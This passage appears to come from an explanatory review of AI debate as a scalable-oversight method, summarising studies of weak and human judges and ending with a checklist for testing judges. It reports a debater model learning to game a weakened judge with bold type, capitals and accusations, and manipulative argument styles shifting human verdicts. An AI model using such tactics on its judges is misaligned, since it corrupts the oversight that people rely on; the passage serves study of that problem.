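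However, the judges couldn't read the story, so any source of quotations could help them a lot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks skill instead of information. It used AI models as judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, though, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

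A single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent to argue against the chosen answer made the judge slightly less accurate when that answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

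### Newer experiments with human judges

Debate could still fail with people who already hold strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from one adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for skeptics, who had the most to correct.

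In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then chose again after getting help. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

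The rise of 16 points probably overstates how much the debate helped. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have risen by almost 9 points if the debate had merely confused its members into guessing. But another group started at 52% and reached 63% after the debate, then gained nothing more from discussing it together. Random guessing can't explain that group's improvement, although the rise wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

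In this study, people who were more confident were right more often. When Carro and colleagues combined these two groups, people were right 61% of the time after the debate, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Dutta and Moharir's AI judges, by contrast, always reported confidence between 70 and 100, even in verdicts they then reversed.

Human judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

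### Newer experiments with model judges

In the 2025 COVID-19 study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Carro and colleagues' results were less favorable. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

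They also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate, which gives a rare chance to compare changes in both directions. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold true beliefs about the general topic and others to hold false ones. Judges in the minority then heard counterarguments from the majority, whichever side was right. These are the results for minority judges on panels of seven:

| Panel | Judges with true beliefs who gave up the right answer | Judges with false beliefs who adopted the right answer |
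|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models with different personas | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the panels of identical models, a change of mind was about twice as likely to be a mistake as a correction, assuming that judges in the minority were equally likely to start out right or wrong. An onlooker who saw a judge give in should therefore have become more confident in the judge's original answer. On the mixed panels, a change was 2.5 times as likely to be a correction. Copies of one model probably share many of the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence, as with actuaries who all use the same method.

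In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps. One AI system solved a coding problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Debate raised the judges' scores in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the first system. The score gave equal weight to how well judges identified right and wrong solutions. In these three pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. So the judges had become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject any solution.

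In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. Those judges also became less careful with a critic present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%. In the remaining cases, it mostly summarized what the critic had said. Relying on a critic's word can be reasonable only if the critic is more reliable than one's own judgment.

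With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't be sure which of these differences mattered. They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides then rebut each other neither helped nor hurt.

Rebuttals may matter more when developers use the verdicts for training, since the debaters can then learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models with a deliberately weakened judge. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it saw an answer, a criticism and a rebuttal, less so with only an answer and a criticism, and least with the answer alone. But the critic could easily sway this judge, and the first debater learned to respond with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Researchers who test a judge only against untrained debaters would not see such tactics.

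### Questions whose answers nobody knows

All these tests need questions with known answers, or at least human verdicts for comparison. Anna's question will have no known answer until 2060, and many legal questions never get an undisputed one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue that a judge in such cases should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilled advocate always wins.

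The researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. To measure how much AI judges' decisions depended on who was arguing, they had AI advocates of varying quality argue each side. They also compared trials with two opposing advocates to trials with only one, because a judge that seems easy to persuade when it hears one side may be harder to persuade when it hears both.

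This method can show that a judge depends too much on the advocates, though it can't show that the judge's decisions are right. Some dependence is reasonable, because better advocates may find better arguments. Anna could try something similar by giving an AI judge a skillful case against the fund and a clumsy one for it, then switching which side gets the skillful case. If the judge sides with the skillful case both times, she learns little about the fund from its verdicts.

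### A checklist for testing a judge

1. Record the judge's answer and confidence before it sees any argument.
2. Argue against wrong answers as well as right ones, with arguments of similar quality, and include some challenges that support the judge's first answer.
3. Include a neutral request to reconsider, an empty argument and an argument about something else.
4. Report the results for right and wrong answers separately, and calculate d′, c and the likelihood ratio of a change.
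5. Test bare reports of disagreement separately from arguments, using some sources that are reliable and some that object to everything.
6. Let the persuader try many arguments and use the best, if real opponents could do the same.
7. Compare a debate with the judge working alone as well as with a single adviser, and check that the critic is better than the judge.
8. Use the same model, settings and kind of question as in the real task, and test again whenever any of them changes.
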